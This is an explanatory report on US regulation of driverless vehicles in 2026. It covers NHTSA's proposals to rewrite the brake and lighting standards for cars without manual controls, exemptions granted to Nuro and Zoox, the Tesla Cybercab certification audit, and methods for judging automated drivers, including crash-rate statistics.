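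The plan resembles Google's earlier suggestion that its car should count as compliant if its sensors received at least what a driver would see. NHTSA refused in 2016 because it had no way to check this, and the cylinders could provide a way. But they may be a worse proxy for software than for people. A driver who can see a cylinder on a screen can also see a toddler, while software that detects every cylinder might miss a crouching toddler, and a developer could train it specifically on cylinders. Detection also helps only if the car then stops. NHTSA has not yet published its proposed wording, so it may still address both problems.

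In the same agenda, NHTSA lists a change to the stability control standard, FMVSS 126, but does not say which replacement for the steering-wheel test it prefers. It also lists two long standards on occupant protection, FMVSS 201 and 208, which it revised heavily in 2022. This time, it wants to address only their sun visor requirement.

### The brake proposal

On 26 June 2026, NHTSA proposed a more complicated set of changes to the brake standard, FMVSS 135. Only vehicles with manual controls would still need a foot control for the service (ordinary) brakes and a hand or foot control for the parking brake. NHTSA proposed this partly for safety, because a passenger who pressed a pedal, by accident or on purpose, could interfere with the automated driving system.

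The stopping distances would stay the same for every vehicle. From 100 km/h, a car with cold brakes must stop within 70 metres, according to Ganesh Shete, a vehicle compliance specialist writing in Automotive Testing Technology International. With hot brakes, it must stop within 89 metres in at least one of two consecutive attempts.

In a car with a brake pedal, testers measure stopping distance from the point where the driver applies force to the pedal. In a car without manual controls, they would measure it from the point where the ADS transmits the electronic command to brake, according to Crowell & Moring's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). A part such as a linear actuator, which pushes in a straight line, then turns the command into physical braking force. The proposal defines that part as the "service brake control", the term it uses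 for the pedal in other cars.

NHTSA considers the two starting points functionally equivalent, which seems right. At 100 km/h, a car covers nearly 28 metres per second. If the actuator takes a tenth of a second to respond, the car uses up almost 3 of its 70 metres, so a slow actuator counts against the manufacturer. Like the old test, the new one would exclude the time the driver or software takes to decide to brake. Sidley reports that NHTSA acknowledged its amendment would not cover whether an ADS brakes when traffic requires it. NHTSA is working separately on requirements for how an ADS drives.

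It was easier to keep the required stopping distances than to work out how to test them. In a conventional test, an instrument on the brake pedal measures how hard somebody presses it. Without a pedal, the tester would follow the manufacturer's specifications for the braking command, which might be a target deceleration, a requested torque, or an actuator position. Shete notes that the industry has not agreed which electronic signal corresponds to a human driver's panic stop. An independent laboratory would also need the manufacturer's proprietary signal definitions to send the command.

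A manufacturer would thus supply part of its own test. It would not gain by choosing a weak command, because the car would take longer to stop. But it could choose a stronger command than the ADS would ever send on the road, and the car would then stop faster in the test than in traffic. NHTSA could reduce this risk by requiring evidence that the ADS sends the same command in a real emergency.

Brakes lose friction as they heat up, and software that aims for a fixed deceleration will apply more pressure to compensate. Shete points out that the proposal does not settle whether testers should leave this compensation switched on. Leaving it on would seem to fit a performance rule, since the car will use it on the road, but testers would then learn less from a pass about how close the brakes were to their limit.

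NHTSA would also replace the pedal requirement with a requirement that systems on board the vehicle activate the brakes, which rules out a car that can brake only on a signal from outside. This is a design rule, though it leaves the manufacturer free to choose the computer and the actuator. The rule presumably guards against a lost connection. A performance rule could instead set a distance within which the car must stop after losing its connection, but NHTSA would then have to choose the distance and test it.

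The parking brake changes would apply to all light vehicles, including those with drivers. FMVSS 135 requires a parking brake "of a friction type", a restriction that dates from when the parking brake might also have to serve as an emergency brake. NHTSA proposed to remove the restriction so that manufacturers could use a mechanical lock on the drivetrain instead. The brake would still have to hold the vehicle for five minutes on a 20% grade, facing uphill and downhill. It would also still have to stay engaged by mechanical means alone, which excludes a fully electric brake that might release if the power failed. This remaining design rule covers a danger that the five-minute test misses, since a car may be parked on a hill for weeks and its battery may die in that time.

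Finally, NHTSA proposed to change who sees the brake warning light. The light must now be in the driver's clear view. In a car without manual controls, it would have to be visible from every seat, so that passengers could decide whether to use the vehicle. It would no longer have to come on whenever the parking brake is engaged, because the ADS monitors that brake itself. NHTSA also asked whether a phone notification or another in-vehicle alert might work better. None of these alerts would help when a robotaxi is driving empty to a pickup, so the ADS has to respond sensibly to a brake fault by itself.

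### A new design rule for lamps

Unlike the brake proposal, which removes a device, the lighting proposal of October 2026 specifies a new one. *Blue-green lights could signal driverless operation under NHTSA proposal* (Garner-Bunch, 2026) reports that the changes to FMVSS 108 would remove unnecessary manual controls and allow special identification lights. These "ADS marker lamps" would be cyan and come on only when nobody in the vehicle has to watch the road. Manufacturers could leave them out, but any that installed them would have to follow rules on colour, mounting and visibility (Potter, *Feds Wants Robotaxis To Use Cyan Lights To Signal Self-Driving Mode*). *U.S. Draft Would Allow Cyan Lamps* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives the specification as four to eight steady lights at least 15 inches above the ground.

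There is a good argument for a design rule here, because a signal is useful only if other people know what it means, and they could hardly keep track if one company chose cyan and another chose purple. The benefit comes from uniformity, as it did with the headlamp sizes that the Sixth Circuit upheld in 1975. Making the lamps optional gives up some of that benefit. A police officer who sees cyan lamps could still conclude that nobody in the car is watching the road, but a car without them might have nobody watching either.

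### What first responders might lose

NHTSA said the brake proposal would remove costs "without detriment to vehicle safety". The American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators (AAMVA, 2026), which represents officials who register vehicles and enforce traffic law, disagreed in a letter of 26 August. It argued that human-operated controls have let first responders handle vehicles safely in emergencies, and that removing them is especially worrying when a vehicle stops working. AAMVA urged NHTSA to keep manual braking controls for passengers and first responders, and to defer the amendment until NHTSA had settled how the replacements should work.

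AAMVA's letter identifies a use of the brake pedal that NHTSA's stopping tests do not measure, though it gives no example of an emergency in which a responder needed the pedal and no estimate of how often this happens. Anyone who can drive can get into a conventional car and stop it from rolling or help move it out of the way. No standard had to require this separately, because the driver's controls already made it possible. A restated rule could require every vehicle to give responders a way to immobilise it, release its parking brake and move it, and leave the method to the manufacturer. Somebody would then have to test whether a firefighter who had never seen the vehicle could do these things quickly.

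Passengers would also lose a way to stop the car. NHTSA wrote in a footnote that it was "taking no position at this time" on how a passenger should tell the vehicle to stop, or how the ADS should respond. It plans to rely on its power over defects for now, and on performance standards for the ADS later. AAMVA wanted concrete requirements first, warning that manufacturers might otherwise provide inconsistent controls. It is reasonable for NHTSA to worry that a passenger might step on a pedal by mistake, and for passengers to want a way to stop. A stop button that sends a request to the ADS might satisfy both, and NHTSA could standardise what the button does without specifying the electronics behind it.

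The AFL-CIO's Transportation Trades Department (TTD, 2026), a federation of transport unions, asked NHTSA to withdraw the brake proposal. It wanted enforceable standards for automated vehicles before companies deploy them. TTD has an interest in preserving driving jobs, and it argued that some commercial vehicles will always need human operators. But its best evidence was a letter NHTSA sent to developers on 8 July 2026, in which the agency described a "clear pattern" of driverless vehicles interfering with first responders. Vehicles had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances, and failed to recognise flares, smoke and traffic cones.

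These incidents support standards for how vehicles drive more than they support keeping the pedal, because a vehicle that does not recognise a flare will drive past it with or without a pedal. But the incidents also suggest that firefighters will keep finding driverless vehicles in their way. Most of these vehicles have so far kept a steering wheel and pedals, so a firefighter may be able to move one manually. That option will disappear as manufacturers use the freedom NHTSA is offering them to leave out these controls.

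Both groups did agree with part of NHTSA's approach. AAMVA supported the ban on brakes that respond only to signals from outside the vehicle, and added that any remote operator should hold a proper driving credential. TTD agreed with NHTSA that the interference with first responders was disturbing, but thought the right response was to regulate the vehicles before making them easier to build.

### From the 2018 request to December 2026

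NHTSA first asked the public about removing these barriers in February 2018. Since then, it has completed one major revision for vehicles without manual controls.

| Date | Step | Standards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| February 2018 | Request for comment on regulatory barriers | General |
| May 2019 | Advance notice on testing vehicles without manual controls | General |
| March 2020 | Proposed rule on occupant protection | Crashworthiness |
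| March 2022 | Final rule on occupant protection | 13 crashworthiness standards |
| September 2025 | Announcement of three rulemakings | 102; 103 and 104; 108 |
| March 2026 | Proposed rules on gear displays, defrosters and wipers | 102; 103 and 104 |
| April 2026 | Proposed rule on the tyre placard | 110 |
| June 2026 | Proposed rule on brakes | 135 |
| July 2026 | Agenda adds four more standards | 111; 126; 201 and 208 |
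| October 2026 | Proposed rule on lighting | 108 |

The occupant protection rule took two years from proposal to final text, and the proposals of March 2026 came four years after that. Besides drafting, NHTSA was paying for research during this time on how to reword and test the standards, which eventually evaluated 81 of them. Even so, the nine words on gear displays came eight years after the request for comment.

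As of early December 2026, none of the 2026 proposals appears to have become a final rule. PRIA's *NHTSA Tweaks Rules So Robo-Cars Can Skip Driver-Side Labels* (2026), an entry in a service that tracks regulations, lists no final rule on any of the driverless proposals among its related documents. It shows that comments on the lighting proposal were open until 25 November. NHTSA (2026) extended the comment deadline for the brake proposal by 30 days from 27 July at a law firm's request.

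NHTSA issued 14 final rules on 3 June 2026, which Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026) describes as removing obsolete text from the standards. The rules are part of a wider effort to remove old requirements. In January, NHTSA wrote in the Federal Register (2026) that many standards specified test inputs and hardware suited to "the technology of the 1970s or 1980s". Covington reports that almost forty comments followed, some about manual controls and others about brake and lighting requirements that no longer serve a safety purpose.

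The July agenda covers ten standards in eight rulemakings, and NHTSA has suggested that exemptions for individual vehicles may become unnecessary once it finishes updating the standards. That may be optimistic, because FMVSS 101, which Sidley describes as requiring illuminated indicators and "hand-operated" controls, is not among the ten. NHTSA also proposed applying the defroster and wiper changes only to vehicles built from 180 days after publication, so a rule published in December 2026 would not help manufacturers until June 2027. Until the brake amendment takes effect, FMVSS 135 requires a foot control, and a company needs an exemption to sell a car without one.

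## Exemptions, equivalence and the Cybercab dispute

A company that wants to deploy a car without a brake pedal has four options while NHTSA rewrites the standards. It can wait, fit a pedal that nobody will use, ask NHTSA for an exemption, or certify that the car complies on the grounds that the pedal requirement does not apply to a car with no human driver. An exemption is conditional permission to build or operate a vehicle that does not meet a standard. Zoox, a robotaxi company owned by Amazon, took the fourth option in 2022, argued with NHTSA about it for almost three years, and now operates under an exemption. Tesla has also taken the fourth option with its two-seat Cybercab, and NHTSA opened an investigation on the day the Cybercab service began.

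### General exemptions and research exemptions

Under the Safety Act, NHTSA can grant a general exemption, which lets a manufacturer sell vehicles or run a commercial service with them. In a July 2026 notice, NHTSA listed the four possible grounds:

- Complying would cause substantial economic hardship to a manufacturer that has tried in good faith to comply.
- The exemption would help to develop or field-test a new safety feature that is at least as safe as the standard.
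- The exemption would help to develop or field-test a low-emission vehicle without unreasonably lowering its safety.
- Complying would prevent the manufacturer from selling a vehicle whose overall safety at least equals that of vehicles that meet the standards.

A manufacturer needs only one of these grounds, but NHTSA must also find that the exemption is consistent with the public interest and the Safety Act. It has to publish the application, take comments and publish its decision. Only companies that make no more than 10,000 vehicles a year can claim hardship. On the other three grounds, an exemption covers at most 2,500 vehicles in any 12 months and lasts up to two years, though NHTSA can renew it. This limit allows a robotaxi service in several cities, but a company that wants to sell a mass-market car needs NHTSA to change the standard.

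Research exemptions, which NHTSA calls special exemptions, are easier to get. Applicants do not have to meet any of the four grounds, and NHTSA decides by letter. The exemptions cover seven purposes, including research, demonstrations, training and racing. From 2016 through 2025, NHTSA granted them for more than 460 imported driverless vehicles. Until April 2025 it offered them only for imports, because its regulations for this part of the Act covered nothing else. It then began accepting applications for American-built vehicles without waiting to write new regulations.

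The permission letter that NHTSA (2025) sent to Zoox that August shows how tightly the agency can control a research exemption. It set 28 conditions. Zoox could not keep any fares. Its vehicles had to stay on listed roads, at no more than 25 mph in San Francisco and 45 mph around Las Vegas, and could not drive in heavy rain or in winds above 25 mph. A trained remote assistant had to be ready at all times to make any vehicle stop or pull over. Zoox could run at most 50 vehicles at once until it had reported on a full month of driving and met NHTSA to discuss it. It had one business day to report a crash, and five to report a vehicle that had been stopped in a traffic lane for more than two minutes and could not proceed without help.

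One condition required Zoox to keep staff available to go to any vehicle, take control of it and move it somewhere safe. This is relevant to the worry that state vehicle administrators later raised about removing the brake pedal. The staff can do part of what a firefighter could do with a steering wheel, but only once they reach the vehicle.

Zoox could install newer software that had at least the same functionality as the approved version. But it had to ask NHTSA's permission before changing the vehicles' routes, operating conditions or capabilities, and allow 45 days for a reply, which is a long time for a company that updates its software often. An update that added a capability would seem to meet the functionality condition but still need permission.

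### What has to be as safe as what

Equivalence is the finding that a product that departs from a rule is at least as safe as one that follows it. The FDA makes a related finding, "substantial equivalence", for many medical devices. The four grounds for a general exemption do not all require the same comparison. On the safety-feature ground, NHTSA compares the new feature with the standard it departs from, so cameras that replaced mirrors would have to do at least as well as mirrors. On the overall-safety ground, it compares whole vehicles, so better air bags could in principle make up for a slightly worse view. The low-emission ground only rules out an unreasonable loss of safety, and the hardship ground does not mention equivalence.

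Zoox applied on the overall-safety ground. NHTSA's *Notice of grant of application for temporary exemption* exempts its vehicle from parts of eight standards, and equivalence means something different for each group of them. The exemptions from FMVSS 103 and 104, on defrosters and wipers, cause no loss of safety that Zoox must offset, because its vehicle has no driver to look through the windshield. The same reasoning probably covers FMVSS 201 and 208, where sun visors seem to be the remaining obstacle, and may cover parts of FMVSS 205, on window glass.

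The brake standard, FMVSS 135, does need a comparison, because people in the road depend on the car stopping. Axios' *Zoox's regulatory win is a win for Tesla, too* (2026) gives the example of NHTSA deciding, for an exemption, whether a vehicle stops at least as quickly as a car with a pedal, which can be measured on a test track. Rear visibility, under FMVSS 111, is harder to compare, because NHTSA still has no published test for comparing a sensor's view with a driver's. For an exemption, NHTSA can rely on engineering judgement about one vehicle, but a standard needs a test that every manufacturer can use. This is an advantage of exemptions, though it makes the finding harder for outsiders to check, particularly as Zoox kept parts of its application confidential.

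NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, told Reuters that Zoox's systems clearly "exceed the equivalent performance requirements of a compliant vehicle" (Carrier Management, 2026). He was referring to the vehicle, not how well it drives. In the decision, NHTSA said that no standard sets performance requirements for an automated driving system, and that in deciding on an exemption it had "no authority to require a higher level of safety performance". The finding of equal "overall" safety therefore did not depend on whether Zoox's software drives as well as a person.

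NHTSA did not require Zoox to prove that its driving software was safe, although the software is the newest and probably the most dangerous part of the car. The agency was comparing Zoox's vehicle with cars that meet the standards, and a company can put any driving software it likes in a car with a steering wheel and pedals without asking NHTSA first. If Zoox had to prove that its software was safe while a competitor with an unused steering wheel did not, the competitor would escape scrutiny just by keeping the wheel. The gap is in the standards, and NHTSA could not properly fill it by being stricter with the one company that applied. It did require Zoox, as a condition, to report crashes and inappropriate stops. A finding of equivalence on these terms is not evidence that autonomous vehicles are safe, and Cathy Chase, president of Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, told Axios that there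 was no such evidence yet.

### Conditions that change with the software

NHTSA used to attach conditions to general exemptions only occasionally, and those conditions were fixed for the life of the vehicle. Fixed conditions suit a car that doesn't change after it leaves the factory, but a driverless service may start at low speed in one neighbourhood and, after two years of software updates, cover a whole city at night. A single set of conditions would be either dangerously loose at the start or needlessly strict later. NHTSA also found that trying to anticipate the later stages slowed its reviews.

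In June 2025, NHTSA announced a new approach based on "operational authorizations". The published exemption contains a permanent condition that the manufacturer must follow whatever authorization is in force. NHTSA issues the first authorization along with the exemption, based on what the vehicle can do at that point, and the company can begin service immediately. When the company wants to expand, or a safety problem appears, NHTSA issues a new authorization without changing the exemption. NHTSA already handled research exemptions in much the same way.

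The drawback is that the public can comment on the application but not necessarily on later changes to its terms. In the Federal Register's *Zoox-Receipt of Application for Temporary Exemption* (2026), which drew 120 comments, NHTSA warned that it might change the operational terms by later letters. It promised to publish those letters but did not commit to consulting anyone before sending them. A city could therefore comment on a small daytime service and later learn that NHTSA had authorized a much larger one. Still, requiring a new public proceeding for every expansion would probably lead NHTSA to write looser terms at the start.

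In July 2026, NHTSA also issued an interim final rule, which can take effect before the agency has considered public comments. According to NHTSA's announcement, the rule lets the administrator apply a general exemption to vehicles built before the exemption took effect. This was useful to Zoox, which wanted to use its demonstration fleet of 105 vehicles for paid rides. Scrapping sound vehicles because of their build date would not have made anyone safer. But the rule makes it less risky for companies to build a noncompliant fleet first and ask for permission afterwards.

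NHTSA had proposed a broader scheme in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. The voluntary programme, called AV STEP (the ADS-Equipped Vehicle Safety, Transparency, and Evaluation Program), would have provided a route to exemptions. Companies that joined would have given NHTSA data and had independent assessors examine how they managed safety. NHTSA withdrew the proposal in June 2026.

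By then, companies had little reason to volunteer. NHTSA had opened research exemptions to American vehicles, reasoning that the statute already allowed this without regulations. It had made general exemptions adjustable, and in March 2026 it had begun work on mandatory performance requirements for driving software. These changes probably made the exemption part of AV STEP redundant, but they did not replace the other part, which would have brought independent assessment to the many driverless cars that need no exemption because they have a steering wheel.

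### Nuro, the Origin and Zoox

Nuro, a delivery company, received the first general exemption for a driverless vehicle in February 2020. Its R2 was an electric pod that carried groceries, not people, at up to 25 mph. NHTSA excused it from having mirrors and a conventional windshield, and from part of the rule on backup camera displays. Nuro relied on the low-emission ground, so NHTSA only had to find that the exemption would not unreasonably lower the R2's safety. This was about as easy as such a case could be, because a slow vehicle does less harm in a crash and the R2 had no occupants to protect.

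General Motors had a harder case with the Origin, a passenger shuttle without a steering wheel or pedals that it planned to build for its subsidiary Cruise. It applied for an exemption in February 2022, but NHTSA never ruled on it. In October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco dragged a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path, and California suspended Cruise's driverless permits. GM shelved the Origin in July 2024, blaming regulatory uncertainty about its design and saying that a future version of the Chevrolet Bolt would cost less per vehicle. That December, GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis.

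When GM dropped the Origin, it had a serious crash and large losses to consider as well as the rule about pedals. But waiting more than two years without an answer on an exemption made it easier to choose the Bolt, which had a steering wheel. The robotaxi that dragged the pedestrian also had a steering wheel and pedals, so the exemption process would not have kept it off the road.

Zoox tried to avoid this wait. On 30 June 2022 it certified that its vehicle, which drives equally well in either direction and has no driving controls, met every applicable standard. Zoox (2022) wrote to NHTSA that November that it had used the agency's own tests unchanged for 20 standards and with minor adjustments for four more. For another three, it had devised its own way of applying the controls but left the rest of the test unchanged. In the copy NHTSA published, the answers on individual standards are blacked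 out, including the one on how a vehicle with no steering wheel complied with the turn signal rule.

NHTSA was not persuaded and opened an audit in March 2023. It inspected two vehicles and in December 2024 sent Zoox a report that listed "multiple apparent noncompliances", according to NHTSA's *Certification* (2025), which closed the audit. Zoox's *Request for Exemption under 49 U.S.C. § 30114* (2025) maintained that the company had certified its vehicles in good faith on a reasonable reading of the standards. The company acknowledged NHTSA's position that driverless vehicles still needed hand and foot controls, wipers and mirrors, and applied for a research exemption "in order to resolve this matter". NHTSA granted the exemption and closed the audit on 4 August 2025. Zoox had to cover or remove any statement that the vehicles complied with all the standards.

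Eighteen days later, Zoox applied for a general exemption. NHTSA granted it for up to 2,500 vehicles a year for two years from 31 July 2026, and barred Zoox from selling them to the public. The law firm Baker Donelson describes this as the first general exemption for a driverless passenger vehicle without manual controls. NHTSA took a little over 11 months to decide, compared with about 16 for Nuro. This is some evidence that NHTSA's process is now faster, though the agency had already spent nearly three years examining Zoox's vehicle.

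### The Cybercab audit

Tesla began offering rides in a small number of Cybercabs in Austin, Texas, on 3 September 2026, after telling NHTSA that it had certified them. NHTSA opened an audit that day with *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026). The document estimates that the audit covers 1,000 vehicles and describes the cars as having no "permanently attached" brake pedal, accelerator, steering wheel or mirrors. NHTSA wants to know how far Tesla's certification depended on treating some standards as inapplicable.

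A week later, NHTSA sent Tesla a special order with 21 requests to answer under oath. *NHTSA orders Tesla to prove its Cybercab is legal to sell* (Lambert, 2026) put the amount at stake at $139 million. According to *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* (Rivers, 2026), NHTSA asked how the Cybercab meets the foot control requirement, and also asked about mirrors and the rule that turn signals must cancel when the steering wheel turns. Tesla requested eight more weeks, and NHTSA moved the deadline from 30 September to 30 October. Tesla replied, but its public filing consists of one sentence: "The entirety of this file is confidential business information." As of early December, NHTSA does not appear to have announced a finding.

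NHTSA has also asked whether Tesla used temporary controls to certify the car. Substitute controls worked in Virginia Tech's trials, so temporary ones could be a sensible way to measure the Cybercab's performance, but they would not show that the car has a foot control when it carries passengers. Rivers notes that removing the controls after certification might also break the rule against disabling required safety equipment.

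### Broken or inapplicable?

Tesla's arguments are secret, but Zoox's 2022 letter sets out the case for certifying a car of this kind. Zoox started from the Safety Act, under which a standard must meet a need for safety and suit the type of vehicle. It reasoned that a foot control meets no such need in a car that nobody drives, so it looked at the purpose of each requirement and at how NHTSA had previously applied old wording to new technology.

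Zoox's best precedent is a 1999 letter about a hybrid car whose engine stopped and restarted by itself. The design violated the literal text of FMVSS 102. NHTSA decided that the rule was meant to stop a driver from starting the engine in gear, announced that it would update the wording, and interpreted the standard to allow the car in the meantime. Zoox could fairly argue that a foot control should be treated the same way, especially now that NHTSA has proposed dropping the requirement for cars like its own.

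The opposing argument starts from the text of FMVSS 135, which requires a foot control for the service brakes. The Cybercab has service brakes, so the requirement applies to it, but it has no foot control. If leaving out a required part made the requirement inapplicable, it would bind only companies that already complied. A carmaker could, for example, omit the mirrors from an ordinary car and argue that the mirror rule did not apply.

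That reading would also leave little use for exemptions. Congress allowed departures from the standards only if NHTSA took public comments, made a safety finding and limited the number of vehicles. A company that declares a standard inapplicable avoids all three. The 1999 precedent does not quite fit either, because NHTSA itself supplied the flexible reading in that case but refused to give Google one on the foot control in 2016. Anyone who thinks a standard is unlawful for driverless cars can challenge it in court or petition NHTSA to change it.

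Zoox also relied on a 2020 notice in which NHTSA accepted that a manufacturer acting in good faith may certify a vehicle even if the agency cannot run its exact test on it. This helps with the stability standard, FMVSS 126, because the steering wheel is part of the test procedure and the car may well be stable enough without one. The notice does not help with the foot control, which is itself required.

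So the answer may differ from one provision to another. Tesla's position looks weakest on the foot control. It looks stronger on the turn signals, because a rule about what happens when the steering wheel turns could reasonably be read as covering only cars that have one. Its position on the mirrors is somewhere in between, because FMVSS 111 requires a view for "the driver". The Cybercab has no driver as the regulations define the term, but NHTSA told Google that the software was one. Tesla would need to win on every provision, since a car that violates any standard cannot lawfully be certified as meeting them all.

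The Zoox decision probably helps Tesla on its driving software but counts against it on the controls. Rob Grant, a former Cruise executive, told Axios that the decision removed any question about the performance of Tesla's software, because NHTSA had put on record that this was not central to meeting the standards. But NHTSA also exempted Zoox from part of FMVSS 135 in July, and that exemption would have been unnecessary if the foot control requirement did not apply to driverless cars.

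Tesla may be counting on NHTSA to change the rules before it finishes the audit. When NHTSA announced the audit, it said that it hoped to complete its amendments "in the coming months" but that the existing standards remained in force until then. The amendments alone would not resolve whether Cybercabs built before then comply, because a car has to meet the standards in force when it is built. Under the July rule, however, NHTSA could now exempt Cybercabs that already exist. It ended the Zoox audit in a similar way, granting an exemption without ruling on who had read the standards correctly.

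An exemption would suit Tesla less than it suits Zoox. EconoTimes' *U.S. Safety Agency Sets Oct. 30 Deadline for Tesla Cybercab Answers* (2026) reported that Tesla wants to deliver Cybercabs to customers by the end of the year, and a general exemption would limit it to 2,500 vehicles a year. NHTSA might also forbid sales to the public, as it did with Zoox, which can call in its own fleet when something goes wrong. If Tesla gets an exemption after the fact without a penalty, the next company with an unusual car will have little reason to apply first and wait 11 months for an answer.

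## Setting a performance standard for an automated driver

NHTSA's brake proposal covers how quickly a car without a pedal must stop once its software commands braking, but not whether the software gives that command when a child steps off the kerb. FMVSS 127, which NHTSA issued in 2024, requires automatic emergency braking for pedestrians and includes tests with a child crossing the road, but carmakers do not have to comply until September 2029. No federal standard covers driving as a whole. States assess people's driving with a fairly brief road test before they issue a licence. Regulators who want an equivalent for an automated driving system (ADS) have four main candidates: staged tests of driving skills, crash rates, a verbal description of a good driver, and a safety case backed by an audited management system.

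### Four ways to judge a driver

In a scenario test, a tester stages a situation, such as a dummy pedestrian crossing from behind a parked van, and measures how the car responds. This is a performance rule, and it works well for some duties, such as stopping for school buses. Cars from Waymo, the largest US robotaxi operator, have repeatedly failed to slow or stop for them, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). A tester could check for this failure in an afternoon, using a parked bus with flashing lights.

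Developers can run many more scenarios in simulation. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and put its software in the place of one of the human drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. But developers can only test scenarios that somebody has thought of, and these came from human drivers' crashes.

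A crash rate covers situations that nobody thought to include in a staged test. Companies count their crashes per mile, and a regulator or researcher compares that rate with the rate for human drivers on similar roads. This standard is close to an outcome rule, and it has the usual drawback that the evidence is available only after the cars have driven many miles among the public.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a verbal benchmark. It requires ministers to write safety principles under which self-driving vehicles will be at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers. Motorists in Britain already commit an offence if they fall below the standard of a competent and careful driver, so courts have long practice in applying nearly the same phrase to particular pieces of driving. The benchmark is also higher than the standard of the average driver, because the average includes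 people who are drunk or looking at their phones. However, it doesn't give engineers specific figures, such as how much room to leave a cyclist.

Waymo has tried to quantify a similar idea. It compares its software's ability to avoid collisions with that of a modeled driver who is unimpaired and has "eyes on the conflict". Waymo says it cannot easily turn this model into a crash rate because nobody knows how many miles people drive in that state.

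The fourth approach is mainly a management rule. On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum on vehicle rules adopted a regulation for automated driving, and the United States voted for it along with China, Japan and Europe. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) summarises the draft, which sets some requirements for driving and for how the ADS interacts with its users. The draft also requires the manufacturer to run a safety management system, submit a valid safety case and monitor its vehicles after deployment. A reviewer examines the company's evidence, including the test environment that produced it, instead of relying only on a test of the car.

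The American vote does not bind American carmakers. Each country in the agreement is expected to start adopting all or part of the regulation under its own procedures. A country that finds it cannot do so sends the forum a written explanation.

| Candidate | What somebody assesses | Who does it | When |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scenario test | Behaviour in staged situations | A tester following a set procedure | Before sale, with later checks |
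| Crash rate | Crashes per mile, against human drivers | Companies report; regulators or researchers compare | After deployment |
| "Careful and competent" driver | Whether the driving is as safe as a good driver's | The government | Before authorisation and in use |
| Safety case and audited management system | The company's argument, evidence and processes | The company writes; an authority or auditor reviews | Before deployment, with monitoring afterwards |

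### Proving safety by mileage

A crash-rate standard requires enough miles of driving to distinguish a safe fleet from a lucky one. Suppose that deaths occur independently at a constant rate of *r* per mile. The chance of driving *m* miles without a death is then e^(−*rm*), which falls to 5% when *m* equals ln(20)/*r*, or about 3/*r*. A fleet that has driven 3/*r* miles without a death has shown, with 95% confidence, that its death rate is below *r*.

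The US rate has stayed between about 1.1 and 1.4 deaths per 100 million miles since 2014, according to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026), which gives 1.34 for 2022. The test gets easier as human drivers get worse. To pass, a fleet would need to drive 273 million miles without a death at a rate of 1.1, but only 224 million at 1.34. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation did this calculation in *Driving to Safety* (2016) with a rate of 1.09 and got 275 million. They calculated that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

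Passing the test would show only that the fleet is no worse than human drivers. To measure its death rate to within 20% with 95% confidence, the fleet would have to record about 96 deaths, because the relative error in a count falls with the square root of the count, and 1.96/√96 is 0.2. At the death rate RAND used, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years of driving for the 100 cars.

Fleets are now much bigger than RAND's 100 cars. Waymo had driven 170.7 million miles without a human driver by the end of 2025, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), and 271.3 million by the end of June 2026, according to Waymo. That is about the distance RAND thought would take a decade. At its early 2026 pace, Waymo would still need 44 years to drive 8.8 billion miles.

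Those 271 million miles are not directly comparable with RAND's 275 million, because RAND counted deaths per mile and a company counts crashes involving its own vehicles. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles of driving, but each car has crashed once in 100 miles. Waymo uses this example to show that comparing its crashed vehicles per mile with human crashes per mile would make its cars look twice as dangerous as they are.

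*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) provides a better-matched figure. Human drivers in Waymo's cities were involved in fatal crashes 4,895 times over about 222 billion miles, excluding freeways. That is 2.2 per 100 million miles, so 3/*r* is only 136 million miles. But the formula assumes no fatal crashes. After one, the 3 becomes 4.7 and a fleet needs 215 million miles. After two, it needs 286 million. A company with Waymo's mileage would pass with one fatal crash and fail with two, even if other drivers caused both. Waymo does not report fatal crashes as a separate category, and considers its mileage too low for a meaningful comparison.

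### Waymo's crash record

Less severe crashes are more common, so comparing their rates gives results sooner. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon, Chen and colleagues, 2025) is the newest peer-reviewed comparison. It covers 56.7 million miles without a human driver and sorts crashes into eleven types. The main results, listed in eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good*, include 96% fewer crashes at intersections and 92% fewer with pedestrians. Waymo has since applied the same method to all 271.3 million miles.

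Waymo supplied much of this research, so an outside check is valuable. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group that insurers fund, read the narrative of every crash that companies reported to NHTSA from July 2021 to December 2024. They considered whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police, ignoring the cost of the sensors and the company's name on the car. They judged 78% of the crashes too minor to report. That left 64 crashes in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers.

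Insurance claims are a third kind of evidence. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* describes a study of claims over 25.3 million miles that compared Waymo with all drivers and with drivers of recent cars, which have more safety equipment.

| Comparison | Driverless miles | Outcome | Reduction against human drivers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
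| Kusano and colleagues | 56.7 million | Suspected serious injuries | 85% |
| Waymo, to June 2026 | 271.3 million | Crashes with a serious injury or death | 95% |
| Waymo, to June 2026 | 271.3 million | Crashes with any reported injury | 82% |
| Insurance study | 25.3 million | Bodily injury claims, against recent cars | 90% |
| Teoh and colleagues | About 50 million | Crashes a person would report to the police | 68% |

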